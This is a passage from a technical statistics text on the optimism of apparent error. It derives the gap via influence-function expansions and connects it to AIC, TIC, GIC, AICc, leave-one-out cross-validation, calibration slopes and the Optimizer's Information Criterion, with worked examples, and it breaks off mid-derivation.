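Half of the gap comes from the apparent error falling below the best-in-class risk, and half from the true error rising above it. The two halves are equal, up to smaller terms, in each sample as well as on average, because the same ½dᵀHd appears in steps 1 and 2.

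Step 2 requires the sample loss to be flat at θ̂. Iyengar and colleagues point out that most earlier derivations expand around θ̂ in this way, and so apply only to exact, unconstrained minimisers of the scoring loss. They expand around θ* instead, where the sample loss has a slope. This slope times d gives the double sum over pairs, and the quadratic terms in the two errors cancel.

The equal split is a special feature of the matched case. If we predict every observation by cX̄ for a fixed number c, the limiting parameter is θ* = cμ. Its expected squared error is σ² + (1 − c)²μ², and the algebra for the mean gives

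expected true error = σ² + (1 − c)²μ² + c²σ²/n

expected apparent error = σ² + (1 − c)²μ² − (2c − c²)σ²/n

With c = 1/2, three quarters of the gap lies below the risk of θ* and one quarter lies above it. With c = −1, both errors are above that risk. The general formula gives the correct gap in both cases. The influence function of cX̄ is c(x − μ) and the gradient at cμ is −2(x − cμ), so −E[∇m·IF] = 2cσ².

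### Checking the expansion against the mean

For the ordinary sample mean under squared loss, every term of the two-argument expansion has a simple form:

| Term | Value in one sample | Average | In the apparent error | In the true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ(P, P) | σ² | σ² | yes | yes |
| Fitting | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Scoring | (1/n) Σ(X_i − μ)² − σ² | 0 | yes | no |
| Curvature | (X̄ − μ)² | σ²/n | yes | yes |
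| Mixed | −2(X̄ − μ)² | −2σ²/n | yes | no |

The averages add up to σ²(1 − 1/n) for the apparent error and σ²(1 + 1/n) for the true error, matching the direct calculation. The matrix formula gives the same gap of 2σ²/n, since H = 2 and V = 4σ², so V/H = 2σ². The fitting term is zero because μ minimises the expected loss. The curvature term raises both errors, but the mixed term lowers the apparent error by twice as much.

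This example has no remainder, because the loss is quadratic and the estimate is a plain average. Most models have one. Suppose that the data are waiting times with an exponential distribution and mean μ, and that the loss for predicting a mean of θ is log θ + x/θ. The sample mean minimises the average loss. Its apparent error is log X̄ + 1 and its true error is log X̄ + μ/X̄, so the optimism is μ/X̄ − 1. For exponential data, the average of μ/X̄ is n/(n − 1), which makes the expected optimism exactly

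1/(n − 1) = 1/n + 1/n² + 1/n³ + …

The general formula gives a leading term of E[(X − μ)²]/(nμ²) = 1/n. With 10 observations, the leading term is 0.100 and the exact gap is 0.111. With 100 observations, they are 0.0100 and 0.0101.

The next correction is of order 1/n², by the same kind of counting. A third-order term is a sum over triples of observations, divided by n³. A triple averages to zero if any observation appears in it only once, so only the n triples that repeat a single observation contribute, and n/n³ = 1/n². In a fourth-order term, two different observations can each appear twice. This happens in about 3n² of the n⁴ combinations, so this term is also of order 1/n².

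### Conditions for the formula

The observations must be independent draws from P, and the derivation also needs five further conditions.

The expected loss must have second derivatives near θ*, but the loss on a single observation may have corners. Iyengar and colleagues cover losses with finitely many corners by replacing them with ever closer smooth approximations. A simple example is absolute error, |x − θ|, whose expected value is minimised by the median. An observation above the median raises the median at the rate 1/(2f), however far above it lies, where f is the density of the data at the median. The gradient is always −1 or +1, so the leading term is 1/(2fn), or 1.25/n for standard normal data.

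The number of parameters must stay fixed as n grows. The trace adds up one contribution for each parameter, but the neglected terms can grow faster than that. In the earlier least-squares table, with 50 coefficients and 100 observations, the exact gap for new inputs was about 50% larger than the leading term.

**H must be invertible.** H⁻¹ does not exist if the expected loss has no curvature in some direction at θ*. Linear objectives have no curvature in any direction. Iyengar and colleagues note that with such objectives a single observation can change the solution substantially, which an influence function cannot approximate.

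The estimator must be **asymptotically linear**, meaning that the error θ̂ − θ* equals the average of the influence functions plus a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n. Iyengar and colleagues allow an approximate minimizer, but its average loss may exceed the minimum only by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/n, because a larger excess could be as big as the gap itself. The loss may have several minima if the procedure settles on one of them as n grows.

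A derivative along each fixed direction doesn't guarantee this linearity, because, as *Functional Delta Method* explains, the direction from P to P_n changes with every new observation. The theorem in that chapter therefore requires Hadamard differentiability, which means that the linear approximation must still hold when the direction varies, as long as the direction converges. Even this theorem can't determine the optimism, because it allows any remainder that shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the whole gap is small enough to fit in that remainder. Determining the optimism requires control of the second-order terms.

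The formula is accurate only if the remainder is small in expectation, and a remainder can be negligible in almost every sample without meeting that condition. Suppose outcomes equal 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, and a model predicts the same probability for every case. Under log loss, the best fit is the share of ones in the sample. The loss is smooth near 0.1, its curvature there is positive, and the estimate is an exact average, so the formula gives a gap of 1/n. But a sample of 100 cases has about 3 chances in 100,000 of containing no ones. The fitted probability is then zero, and the log loss of the next 1 is infinite. Such samples are possible at every n, so the expected true error and the expected gap are always infinite. If we keep the fitted probability between 0.001 and 0.999, the expectation becomes finite and the formula holds again.

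Published derivations often skip this point. *A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (2024) observes that the standard proofs for Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which applies the formula to likelihoods, ignore the remainder when they take expectations and then rely on the estimate being approximately normal. Approximate normality describes typical samples, so it does not determine how much rare samples affect an average.

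Iyengar and colleagues bound the remainders in expectation. They assume that the part of θ̂ − θ* that the influence functions miss has a mean square that shrinks faster than 1/n. This part enters the gap only when multiplied by the average gradient's deviation from its expected value, which is of order 1/√n, so the product shrinks faster than 1/n. But their proof wrongly concludes that, because the average second derivative converges to H, even its largest possible deviation from H vanishes. For example, the share of heads in n fair coin tosses converges to 1/2, but all n tosses can come up heads however large n is. The step is easy to repair for smooth losses by assuming that the second derivatives have finite variance and that the fourth moment of √n(θ̂ − θ*) stays bounded.

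### How this differs from plug-in bias in semiparametric statistics

Semiparametric statisticians, who estimate a single quantity without assuming a full model for the data, use the same expansion to study plug-in bias. Plug-in bias is a different problem from optimism and is usually larger.

A typical target is the average effect of a treatment. The analyst fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the treatment and background variables. The estimated effect is the average difference between the predictions with and without treatment. The regression is called a nuisance function because the estimate depends on it but it isn't of interest itself. Hines, Dukes and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying statistical learning based on efficient influence functions*, explain that machine learning methods are designed to reduce prediction error rather than to estimate the effect accurately,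 and that the resulting bias may shrink too slowly for the usual confidence intervals.

In the derivation of optimism, we substitute P_n for P, so the first-order term is an average of independent influence functions and has mean zero. The semiparametric analyst instead substitutes an estimated distribution that contains the fitted regression. If that regression is systematically wrong, the first-order term no longer averages to zero. For example, if the predictions for treated people are 0.1 too low on average and those for untreated people are correct, the estimated effect is 0.1 too low. The errors of flexible regressions often shrink more slowly than 1/√n. With 1,000 observations, an error of size n^(−1/3) is 0.1, while sampling noise of size 1/√n is 0.03 and optimism of size 1/n is 0.001.

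*Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a tutorial for epidemiologists, splits the error of such an estimate into four parts:

- ordinary sampling noise, the average of the true influence functions;
- a drift term, which comes from the average of the estimated influence functions over the sample;
- an empirical process term, the change in the influence function due to estimation, averaged over the sample minus its expected value;
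- a second-order remainder.

Adding the average estimated influence function to the estimate removes the drift. Using separate data to fit the nuisance functions makes the empirical process term negligible. That term has the same structure as the mixed term in the expansion of optimism, since both compare the effect of fitting in the sample with its effect in the population. For a confidence interval, the term only has to shrink faster than 1/√n, but to find the optimism we need its average.

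R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains, also depends on a fitted regression but needs no such correction for drift. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) explain why in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*. They estimate the R² of the best possible predictor f₀ by the R² of a fitted predictor f on the sample. They split the error into a scoring part with f₀ held fixed, a fitting part with P held fixed, and a remainder that contains the mixed term. The fitting part would normally be the largest, but R² is flat at its maximiser f₀, so a small error in f has no first-order effect.

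With squared error, using f instead of f₀ raises the expected loss by exactly the average of (f − f₀)². Predictions that are 0.1 too low everywhere lower an estimated mean outcome by 0.1, but they raise the expected squared error by only 0.01. If the error in f shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), its square shrinks faster than 1/√n and becomes negligible next to the sampling noise. Williamson and colleagues prove the same for a large class of measures that the best predictor maximises, though they also restrict how complex the fitted predictors can be, to keep the remainder small.

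Plug-in R² is still optimistic. If we regress a normally distributed outcome on ten useless predictors and an intercept, the R² on 100 observations averages 10/99, or about 0.10, although the best possible predictor has an R² of zero. With 10,000 observations the average is 0.001. The bias shrinks like 1/n, which makes it negligible in large-sample theory but not with 100 observations.

The bias matters most when we ask whether a variable has any predictive value. Williamson and colleagues measure a variable's importance by how much R² falls when the best predictor cannot use it. If the variable is useless, f₀ is the same with and without it, so the scoring parts of the two R² values cancel. This leaves only second-order terms, including the difference in optimism. In least squares, for instance, dropping a predictor can never raise the R² on the fitting sample, so a useless variable almost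 always appears to have some importance. In an earlier paper, the same group found such variables hard to assess, and the 2021 paper gives a separate test for them.

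## What does the leading term become for likelihoods?

When we fit a model by minimising the same loss that later scores it, the leading term of the expected optimism is tr(H⁻¹V)/n. Both matrices usually depend on the unknown distribution P. But if we fit a correct probability model for the data by maximum likelihood, the trace equals the number of parameters, p.

Let f(z; θ) be the probability or density that the model gives to the observation z. The log loss is ℓ(θ; z) = −log f(z; θ). Maximum likelihood minimises the average log loss over the sample, which is minus the log-likelihood divided by n. On new data, the expected log loss is the entropy of P, which is the same for every model, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from P. The limiting parameter θ* therefore gives the distribution in the model that is closest to P by this measure,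 even if no distribution in the model equals P.

### Why H equals V in a correct model

Suppose that the data really have the density f(z; θ*).

1. A density integrates to 1 at every θ, so the derivative of ∫ f dz is zero. Since ∇f = f ∇log f, this means that ∫ f ∇log f dz = 0.
2. Differentiate once more. The product rule gives ∫ f ∇²log f dz + ∫ f (∇log f)(∇log f)ᵀ dz = 0.
3. At θ*, f is the density of the data, so both integrals are expectations. The first is −H and the second is V. Hence H = V.

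H⁻¹V is then the identity matrix, its trace is p, and the expected optimism is approximately p/n per observation. (The differentiation fails if the range of possible outcomes depends on θ, for example if θ is the largest value that can occur.)

In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned this result into a criterion for comparing models. Multiply the apparent error and its correction by 2n, and the result is

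AIC = −2 log L + 2p,

where L is the maximised likelihood and lower values are better. The factor of 2 is only a convention. Efron reached the same correction in 1986 from his covariance formula. He found an expected optimism of 2p/n for the deviance in logistic regression, and the deviance per observation is twice the log loss. In normal regression with known variance, AIC ranks models exactly as Mallows's Cp does, as Stone (1977) points out in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*.

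Correcting the average gap doesn't ensure that every comparison favors the better model. As with Cp, the penalty for a needless parameter is twice the average improvement in fit, but the improvement varies from sample to sample. In large samples, adding a needless parameter to a correct model lowers −2 log L by a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which exceeds the penalty of 2 in 16% of samples.

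### Two wrong models

If the model is wrong, step 3 fails, because the data no longer have the density f. The trace then has to stay as it is, which gives the criterion that Takeuchi published in Japanese in 1976:

TIC = −2 log L + 2 tr(H⁻¹V).

*A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* gives conditions under which both criteria have the right expected value in large samples. These conditions also allow weakly dependent data, such as many time series, if V describes the variance of the summed gradients, including the dependence between them.

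Suppose we fit the mean of 50 observations using a normal model with its variance fixed at 1, when the true variance is 4. Apart from a constant, the loss is (x − θ)²/2. Its curvature is H = 1, and its gradient −(x − θ) has variance V = 4. The gap is therefore 4/50 = 0.08, whereas AIC implies 1/50 = 0.02. The 0.08 is exact because the loss is half the squared error, and the gap for squared error is exactly 2σ²/n.

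On the scale of AIC, the penalty for this mean should be 8 instead of 2, which matters when we decide whether to estimate the mean. Suppose the true mean is zero and the rival model fixes it there. Estimating the mean lowers −2 log L by nX̄², which for normal data is four times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. With a penalty of 2, we would choose the needless parameter in 48% of samples. Raising the penalty to 8 brings this back to 16%.

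Now estimate the variance v as well as the mean μ. The loss is ½ log(2πv) + (x − μ)²/(2v), and its gradient has two components:

- for μ: −(x − μ)/v
- for v: 1/(2v) − (x − μ)²/(2v²)

H is diagonal, with entries 1/v and 1/(2v²), so only the diagonal of V matters. Its first entry is 1/v. The second is the variance of (x − μ)² divided by 4v⁴, or (κ − 1)/(4v²), where the kurtosis κ is the fourth central moment divided by v². Hence

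tr(H⁻¹V) = 1 + (κ − 1)/2 = (κ + 1)/2.

For normal data κ = 3 and the trace is 2, as in AIC. Laplace data have heavier tails, with κ = 6 and a trace of 3.5. For uniform data κ = 1.8, so the trace is 1.4 and the AIC penalty is too large. Shibata (1989) derived the same dependence on the fourth moment in *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection*. *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (Kitagawa, 2025) reports simulations with 1,600 observations in which n times the gap was 2.01 for normal data and 3.50 for Laplace data.

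The wrong variance in the first example distorts model comparisons more than the wrong tails in the second. If we fix the variance at a quarter of its true value in a regression, every coefficient needs four times the AIC penalty, so the error grows with the number of coefficients. If we estimate the variance, and the errors are independent of the inputs, the trace for m coefficients is m + (κ − 1)/2. With ten coefficients and Laplace errors, the trace is 12.5, while AIC uses 11. Two regressions with the same error distribution share the term (κ − 1)/2, so it cancels when we compare them.

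H can be calculated for a loss with corners as long as the expected loss is smooth, as it is for a Laplace model. Kitagawa concludes instead that TIC cannot be calculated for this model, because the second derivative of its log-likelihood with respect to the centre is zero wherever it exists. For Laplace data with scale b, the entries of H and V for the centre are both 1/b², so the trace is 2. This agrees with Kitagawa's finding that AIC works well in that case.

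### Estimators other than maximum likelihood

Konishi and Kitagawa extended the correction in 1996 to models that we score by log loss but fit in some other way, for example by a method that resists outliers. Their derivation, which Kitagawa and Konishi summarise in their later article, uses the functional expansion of the previous section. The estimator's own bias and variance affect the expected log-likelihood equally on the sample and on new data, so they cancel and leave the general formula, applied to log loss:

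expected optimism ≈ (1/n) E[IF(Z)·∇log f(Z; θ*)].

The generalised information criterion (GIC) estimates this expectation with a sample average, multiplies the gap by 2n, and adds the result to −2 log L, where L is now the likelihood at the fitted parameter. For maximum likelihood, IF = H⁻¹∇log f, and GIC reduces to TIC. Shibata treated maximum likelihood with a penalty on the parameters, and Iyengar and colleagues extended the correction from likelihoods to losses from decisions.

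If the model is correct, the leading term is often p even when θ is not estimated by maximum likelihood. Suppose the estimator would recover θ exactly from unlimited data, whatever the value of θ. Changing θ by a small step h changes the density by f·(∇log f)ᵀh, which moves the estimate by E[IF (∇log f)ᵀ]h. The estimate has to move by h, so E[IF (∇log f)ᵀ] is the identity matrix, and its trace is p.

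Kitagawa and Konishi simulated such a case by fitting a normal model to normal data with the median and a rescaled median absolute deviation. With 1,600 observations, their bootstrap estimates of n times the gap averaged 2.01. The fit's extra loss on new data contributed 2.16, and the fitting sample contributed −0.16 because the robust estimates did slightly worse there than the true parameters would have done. For maximum likelihood, each part would be close to 1.

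If the model is wrong, the choice of estimator does affect the gap. When we fit a normal model with the correct fixed variance to Laplace data, n times the gap is 1 if we estimate the centre by the mean and 0.5 if we use the median. Extreme observations pull the median no further than moderate ones do.

### What Stone showed about leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores each observation with a model fitted to the other n − 1, and it arrives at the same trace without any matrices. Removing observation i moves the estimate by about −IF(Z_i)/n, which for maximum likelihood is H⁻¹∇ℓ(Z_i)/n. This raises the loss at Z_i by about ∇ℓᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ/n. Averaged over the observations, the increase is

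leave-one-out error − apparent error ≈ tr(H⁻¹V)/n.

Stone made this argument in 1977. He first obtained the general trace, then replaced it with p by assuming that the model was true. That assumption gives the equivalence of leave-one-out and AIC for which he is often cited. For a wrong model, leave-one-out agrees with TIC, as Shibata emphasised. In the example with variance 4 and 50 observations, leave-one-out adds 0.081 to the apparent error on average, without requiring us to know that the assumed variance is wrong.

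Stone described his derivation as heuristic. Shibata later listed conditions for the equivalence with TIC. In *The asymptotic effect of tuning parameters*, Dæhlen, Hjort and Hobæk Haff (2026) prove Stone's result formally; they knew of no earlier formal proof. They show that the remainder shrinks faster than 1/n, and their theorem also covers estimators other than maximum likelihood.

When two correct models have the same limiting distribution, their sample losses at θ* cancel in the comparison. The remaining noise is of order 1/n, like the difference we want to detect. Dæhlen and colleagues warn that noise in the score hides such a small correction in any single sample, which is too pessimistic in this case. The comparison is informative but unreliable, so the model with the needless parameter still scores better in 16% of samples.

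### Is the estimated trace better than p?

AIC's penalty doesn't have to be estimated, but TIC requires estimating H and V from the same sample, and the result may be so noisy that the cruder p is closer to the truth. *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (2022) notes that AIC is sometimes better for this reason, and because it takes little computation. According to *Improving the Performance and Stability of TIC and ICE* (2023), TIC is rarely used, partly because the trace is numerically unstable and takes a lot of computation. For neural networks, where inverting H is infeasible, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) approximates the trace using only the diagonals of H and V.

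Kitagawa and Konishi simulated the normal model with unknown mean and variance. From their averages and variances, we can calculate the typical (root-mean-square) error of each correction, which shows how much the noise matters. All values are n times the gap, and the AIC correction is always 2.

| Data | n | True value | Average estimated trace | Typical error of estimated trace | Error of AIC |
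|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 25 | 2.27 | 1.88 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Normal | 100 | 2.06 | 1.97 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Normal | 400 | 2.02 | 1.99 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Laplace | 25 | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.55 | 1.88 |
| Laplace | 100 | 3.57 | 3.17 | 1.07 | 1.57 |
| Laplace | 400 | 3.52 | 3.40 | 0.73 | 1.52 |

For normal data, AIC is always more accurate than the estimated trace. For Laplace data the estimated trace is more accurate, but with 25 observations it removes only about a sixth of the error. If the tails were only slightly heavier than normal, AIC would still be more accurate at that sample size.

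The estimated trace is unreliable here because it depends on the fourth moment, much of which comes from rare, extreme observations that a small sample usually lacks. In Kitagawa's simulations with 25 Laplace observations, the estimated fourth moment averaged 5.31 instead of 6, with a standard deviation of almost 9. In *TIC*, a help page for the statistical software R, Yee mentions other authors' advice that the criterion needs quite large samples.

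But the trace isn't always so hard to estimate. In the example with the variance wrongly fixed at 1, it is the variance of the data. With 50 normal observations, the estimated gap averages 0.078 with a standard deviation of 0.016, so it is nearly always closer to the true gap of 0.08 than AIC's 0.02 is. *Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) also reports that a criterion with an extra term based on these two matrices can do better than AIC in small samples, even when the model is correct.

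Using p can be defended when some of the candidates are nearly right, because a badly wrong model will then have a low likelihood and lose the comparison whatever its penalty. This defence fails when every candidate makes the same mistake, as in the choice between an estimated mean and a mean of zero, where both models had the wrong variance. Using p therefore makes sense for models that pass basic checks of their variance and tails, and estimating the trace makes sense when such a check fails and the sample is large enough. Often it is better to fix the model, for instance by estimating the variance instead of assuming it.

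### The small-sample correction AICc

Even for a correct model, p/n is only the leading term. In normal regression with an unknown variance we can calculate the whole gap, because the fitted coefficients are independent of the estimated variance v̂. Take m coefficients and draw new outcomes at the same inputs. The expected log loss on these outcomes exceeds the apparent error by

½ E[σ²/v̂] (1 + m/n) − ½.

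The expectation of σ²/v̂ is n/(n − m − 2), so the gap is (m + 1)/(n − m − 2). Let k = m + 1 be the total number of parameters, including the variance. The gap is then k/(n − k − 1), and multiplying it by 2n gives the penalty in the corrected criterion:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1).

For a normal mean and variance, k = 2 and n times the gap is 2n/(n − 3). At n = 25 this is 2.27, the true value in the table. With ten parameters, AICc raises the penalty from 20 to 25.6 at n = 50, but only to 20.2 at n = 1,000. Burnham and Anderson, who wrote a standard textbook on model selection, recommend AICc for small samples, according to Stata's *IC note*. AICc approaches AIC as n grows, so using it in large samples does no harm.

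Sugiura (1978) and Hurvich and Tsai (1989) established the AICc correction for normal regression fitted by maximum likelihood, with the true distribution in the model. Outside that setting AICc is only an approximation, and it does not correct for a wrong model. For 25 Laplace observations it gives 2.27, but the true value is 3.88.

AICc also leaves out the extra error at new inputs. With 50 observations, nine coefficients, no intercept and normally distributed inputs with mean zero, AIC gives a gap of 0.200 per observation and AICc gives 0.256. The AICc figure is correct at the old inputs, but the gap at new inputs is 0.285.

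## What if the score is not the loss that was minimised?

AIC and related criteria measure a model by log loss, which is also what maximum likelihood minimises. People who use the model usually care about something else, such as how many predictions are wrong, whether predicted risks match observed ones, or how much money a decision made. The general formula for the gap, −(1/n) E[∇m·IF], allows the score m to differ from the fitting loss, but the gap is then no longer a count of parameters. It depends on the score as well as the model, and it can be negative.

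### Counting mistakes after logistic regression

Logistic regression models the log-odds of a binary outcome, log(π/(1 − π)), as a linear function tᵀα of the inputs t. Suppose we fit α by maximum likelihood, predict 1 whenever the estimated probability is above 1/2, and score the model by its share of wrong predictions. This score changes only in jumps, because a tiny change in α leaves nearly every prediction unchanged. The gradient of the score is therefore zero at almost every observation, and applying the general formula carelessly gives a gap of zero.

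Efron avoided gradients in 1986 by starting from covariances. When y and ŷ are both 0 or 1, the expression y + ŷ − 2yŷ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Comparing old outcomes with new ones at the same inputs, as for squared error, again leaves twice the covariance of each outcome with its own prediction. For independent binary outcomes this is

expected optimism = (2/n) Σ π_i(1 − π_i) [Pr(ŷ_i = 1 | y_i = 1) − Pr(ŷ_i = 1 | y_i = 0)].

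The bracket measures how much a case's outcome changes the prediction for that case. A case that would get the same prediction whatever its outcome adds nothing to the gap.

For logistic regression, the bracket has a simple approximation. Let d_i be the variance of the fitted log-odds at case i. Switching y_i from 0 to 1 raises the fitted log-odds there by about d_i, so the prediction flips only if the log-odds lay within d_i of the threshold. Over repeated samples, the fitted log-odds is roughly normal with standard deviation √d_i, and its centre lies at some distance c_i from the threshold. The chance of landing in a window of width d_i is the width times the density, which gives

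expected optimism ≈ (2/n) Σ π_i(1 − π_i) √d_i φ(c_i/√d_i),

where φ is the standard normal density. Logistic regression software reports everything needed to estimate this.

Although the score for a single prediction jumps, the average over many cases changes smoothly as the boundary moves across them, and the gap is usually still of order 1/n. Each d_i shrinks like 1/n, and only cases within about √d_i of the threshold contribute. The share of such cases and the contribution of each both shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n. If g is the density of the true log-odds at the threshold, and D is the average of n·d_i among cases at the threshold, the leading term is gD/(2n).

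This smoothing requires inputs that are spread out. If the inputs take only a few fixed values, the contribution from a value away from the threshold shrinks exponentially fast as n grows, while the contribution from a value exactly on the threshold is of order 1/√n.

### Field goals and a simulation

Efron's example was a professional football player who attempted 100 field goals between 1969 and 1972. A logistic regression with two coefficients, fitted to the distance of each kick, mispredicted 31 of the outcomes, an apparent error of 0.310. The estimated gap was 0.012. Efron then drew 20 of the 100 kicks at random and fitted the model again. The apparent error was 0.400 and the estimated gap was 0.066, about five times as large as with all 100 kicks.

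To check the approximation, he simulated new outcomes from the fitted probabilities, refitted the model each time and measured the gap directly. The gap averaged 0.0120 for the full data and 0.059 for the subset. The formula was nearly exact with 100 kicks and slightly too high with 20.

A second experiment drew its data from a known distribution. Each of 100 trials used 20 cases from two equally likely groups, with two predictors, only one of which was useful. The true error averaged 0.342 and the apparent error 0.254, a gap of 0.088. For this design, the density g is 0.352 and D is about 10.1, so the leading term, gD/(2n), is 1.77/n, or 0.088 at n = 20. The close agreement is partly luck, because with 20 cases the window around the threshold is not narrow.

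Efron's formula and leave-one-out cross-validation both estimated the average gap with little bias, but the cross-validation estimates had a standard deviation more than four times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Efron acknowledged, because cross-validation estimates the error at new inputs and doesn't assume that the logistic model is correct. The quantities the two methods estimate differed by only about 0.005 here, but the formula benefited from a correct model.

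Neither method identified the samples in which the apparent error was most optimistic. The formula's estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with the actual optimism, and the cross-validation estimate had a correlation of 0.03. A plausible explanation for the negative correlation is that when the two groups happen to separate cleanly in a sample, the fitted probabilities are extreme and few cases seem to lie near the boundary, so the formula gives a small correction just when the apparent error is most misleading. The correction still helped on average. The true error exceeded the apparent error in 80% of trials and the corrected estimate in 54%.

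The gap depends on the score, even when the fitted probabilities are the same. Under squared error, it is approximately (2/n) Σ [π_i(1 − π_i)]² d_i. The sum of π_i(1 − π_i)d_i is p, and π_i(1 − π_i) is at most 1/4, so this gap cannot exceed p/(2n), which is half the gap for log loss.

### A score that is always perfect

Doctors who use a risk model often want to know whether its predictions are too extreme. One common check is the calibration slope. We fit a second logistic regression that has the model's predicted log-odds as its only input:

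log-odds of the outcome = a + b × predicted log-odds.

The slope is b. A slope of 1 means that the predictions are spread out by the right amount. A slope below 1, which is typical of an overfitted model, means that the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low.

On the fitting sample, unpenalised logistic regression with an intercept always has a slope of exactly 1. The maximum-likelihood estimate α̂ solves

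Σ t_i(y_i − π̂_i) = 0,

with one equation for each coefficient. The intercept's equation says that Σ(y_i − π̂_i) = 0. Multiplying each equation by its own coefficient and adding them up gives Σ(t_iᵀα̂)(y_i − π̂_i) = 0. These two results are exactly the likelihood equations of the second regression at a = 0 and b = 1. Its log-likelihood has a single peak, so that is the fit. (The argument assumes that α̂ is finite and that the predictions are not all the same.)

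The apparent slope is therefore uninformative. It is 1 for both an excellent model and one built on useless inputs, even though the latter's slope on new data is close to zero. All of the variation in the gap comes from the slope on new data.

Least squares has the same property, and the gap is easy to calculate. With 100 observations, ten coefficients, noise variance 1, normal inputs with mean zero, and a true signal with variance 0.5, the covariance between predictions and outcomes on new cases averages 0.5. The predictions have an average variance of 0.5 + 10/89 = 0.61, because errors in the coefficients add variance unrelated to the outcome. The slope of outcomes on predictions is therefore about 0.5/0.61 = 0.82 on new data, compared with 1 on the fitting data.

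A ridge penalty makes the apparent slope misleading in the other direction. The penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero, so Σ(t_iᵀα̂)(y_i − π̂_i) is positive and the second regression gives an apparent slope above 1. This makes the predictions look too cautious, whatever the slope is on new data. Confidence intervals for the slope also have to allow for the refitting of the model.

### Scoring a decision by its cost

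Many models exist only to support a decision, such as how much stock to order or how to divide money among assets. Iyengar and colleagues designed the Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC) for this case. Let m(θ; z) be the cost of the decision that follows from parameter θ when the outcome is z. Then

OIC = (1/n) Σ m(θ̂; Z_i) − (1/n²) Σ ∇m(θ̂; Z_i)·ÎF(Z_i),

where ÎF is the influence function estimated from the sample. The first term is the apparent cost and the second is the general formula with sample averages in place of expectations. It requires no refitting. The parameter can come from minimising the cost itself, or from fitting a probability model and then choosing the best decision under that model.

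The two routes can give quite different gaps. For example, suppose a shop buys a product for 2 and sells it for 5, unsold units are worthless, and daily demand is normal with standard deviation σ. The best order is then the 60th percentile of demand.

- If the shop picks the order with the lowest average cost over n past days, the gap is 2 × 3/(5fn), where f is the density of demand at the best order. For normal demand this is 3.11σ/n.
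- If the shop fits a normal distribution and orders its 60th percentile, the general formula gives 1.99σ/n.

With σ = 20 and 50 days of data, the gaps are 1.24 and 0.80 a day. Both methods estimate the same order, but the normal fit shifts less in the direction that would have lowered each past day's cost.

A small gap does not imply a good decision, though. Iyengar and colleagues give an example with two correlated assets in which a normal model that ignores the correlation has a smaller gap than direct minimisation. Even with unlimited data, the model would put weights of 0.21 and 0.42 on the assets, when the best weights are 0.04 and 0.41. AIC doesn't solve this problem, because the distribution with the highest likelihood need not lead to the best decision. At every sample size tested in simulated stock-ordering problems, OIC chose better ordering rules than AIC, ten-fold cross-validation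 or the apparent cost.

### Why constraints shrink the gap

If the weights of a portfolio must add up to 1, chance features of the sample can still shift money between assets, but they can't raise all the weights at once. The constraint removes one direction in which the weights could fit the noise. If k assets have equally noisy and independent gradients and the same curvature, the gap shrinks to (k − 1)/k of its unconstrained size.

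In the formula, each binding constraint removes the part of the influence function that would violate it. A curved constraint can also add curvature in the remaining directions, which makes the decision less sensitive to the data. Iyengar and colleagues conclude that constraints lower the bias. However, their inequality compares the expressions with and without constraints at the same decision, while a constraint usually moves the best decision, and the costs may be more or less noisy there. Their theory also doesn't cover a constraint that binds in some samples but not in others, because the decision then doesn't change smoothly with the data.

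Restricting the form of the decision has a similar effect. In simulations with ten assets and 50 observations, Iyengar and colleagues compared five ways of choosing a portfolio. The table's last two columns give the average error of each cost estimate, and a plus sign means the estimate was too high.

| Portfolio rule | True gap | Error of OIC | Error of five-fold cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
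| A free weight for each asset | 0.091 | +0.005 | +0.025 |
| One weight for each of two asset classes | 0.070 | +0.008 | +0.022 |
| One weight for all assets | 0.036 | +0.014 | +0.024 |
| Normal model with independent assets | 0.030 | +0.005 | −0.008 |
| Free weights, robust version | 0.089 | −0.006 | +0.025 |

The normal model has 20 parameters, yet it has the smallest gap. Counting parameters would have put it last.

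The robust version minimises the worst average cost over all distributions within a radius ρ of the sample. The apparent cost can't be used to choose ρ, because ρ = 0 minimises it by definition. In an experiment with 40 assets and 100 observations, the best radius was ρ = 1, and OIC followed the true cost curve closely enough to identify it. Five-fold cross-validation overestimated the cost because each of its portfolios used only 80 observations. Leave-one-out performed about as well as OIC but required 100 refits.

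OIC does not always do so well with many parameters. Iyengar and colleagues also fitted regressions to quality ratings of wine by squared error and scored them by a loss that ignores small errors. With 650 wines and a ridge regression on 13 coefficients, the apparent loss was 0.342, OIC gave 0.362 and the loss on the remaining wines was 0.367. When they added squares and products of the inputs and fitted all 92 coefficients without a penalty, the apparent loss fell to 0.242 and the loss on the remaining wines rose to 0.620. OIC gave 0.410, so it made less than half of the necessary correction. Five-fold cross-validation gave 0.838, which was too high by a similar amount. The estimated influence function is unreliable with this many coefficients, and a modified version of it raised the OIC estimate to 0.507.

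### A decision that looks worse on its own data

When a model is scored with the same loss it minimises, the leading term of the gap cannot be negative. A constructed example shows that this term can be negative when the two losses differ.

A bet costs 0.3 for each unit staked and pays a random amount with an exponential distribution and mean 1. The return r on one unit has mean μ = 0.7, variance σ² = 1 and third central moment 2. An investor estimates the mean and variance from n past bets and stakes

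θ̂ = μ̂/σ̂²,

which maximises the estimated expected profit minus half its variance. The investor then scores this rule by average profit alone, so the loss is m(θ; r) = −θr. Its gradient is −r, and the influence function of the stake is

IF(r) = (r − μ)/σ² − μ[(r − μ)² − σ²]/σ⁴.

Multiplying by r and averaging gives

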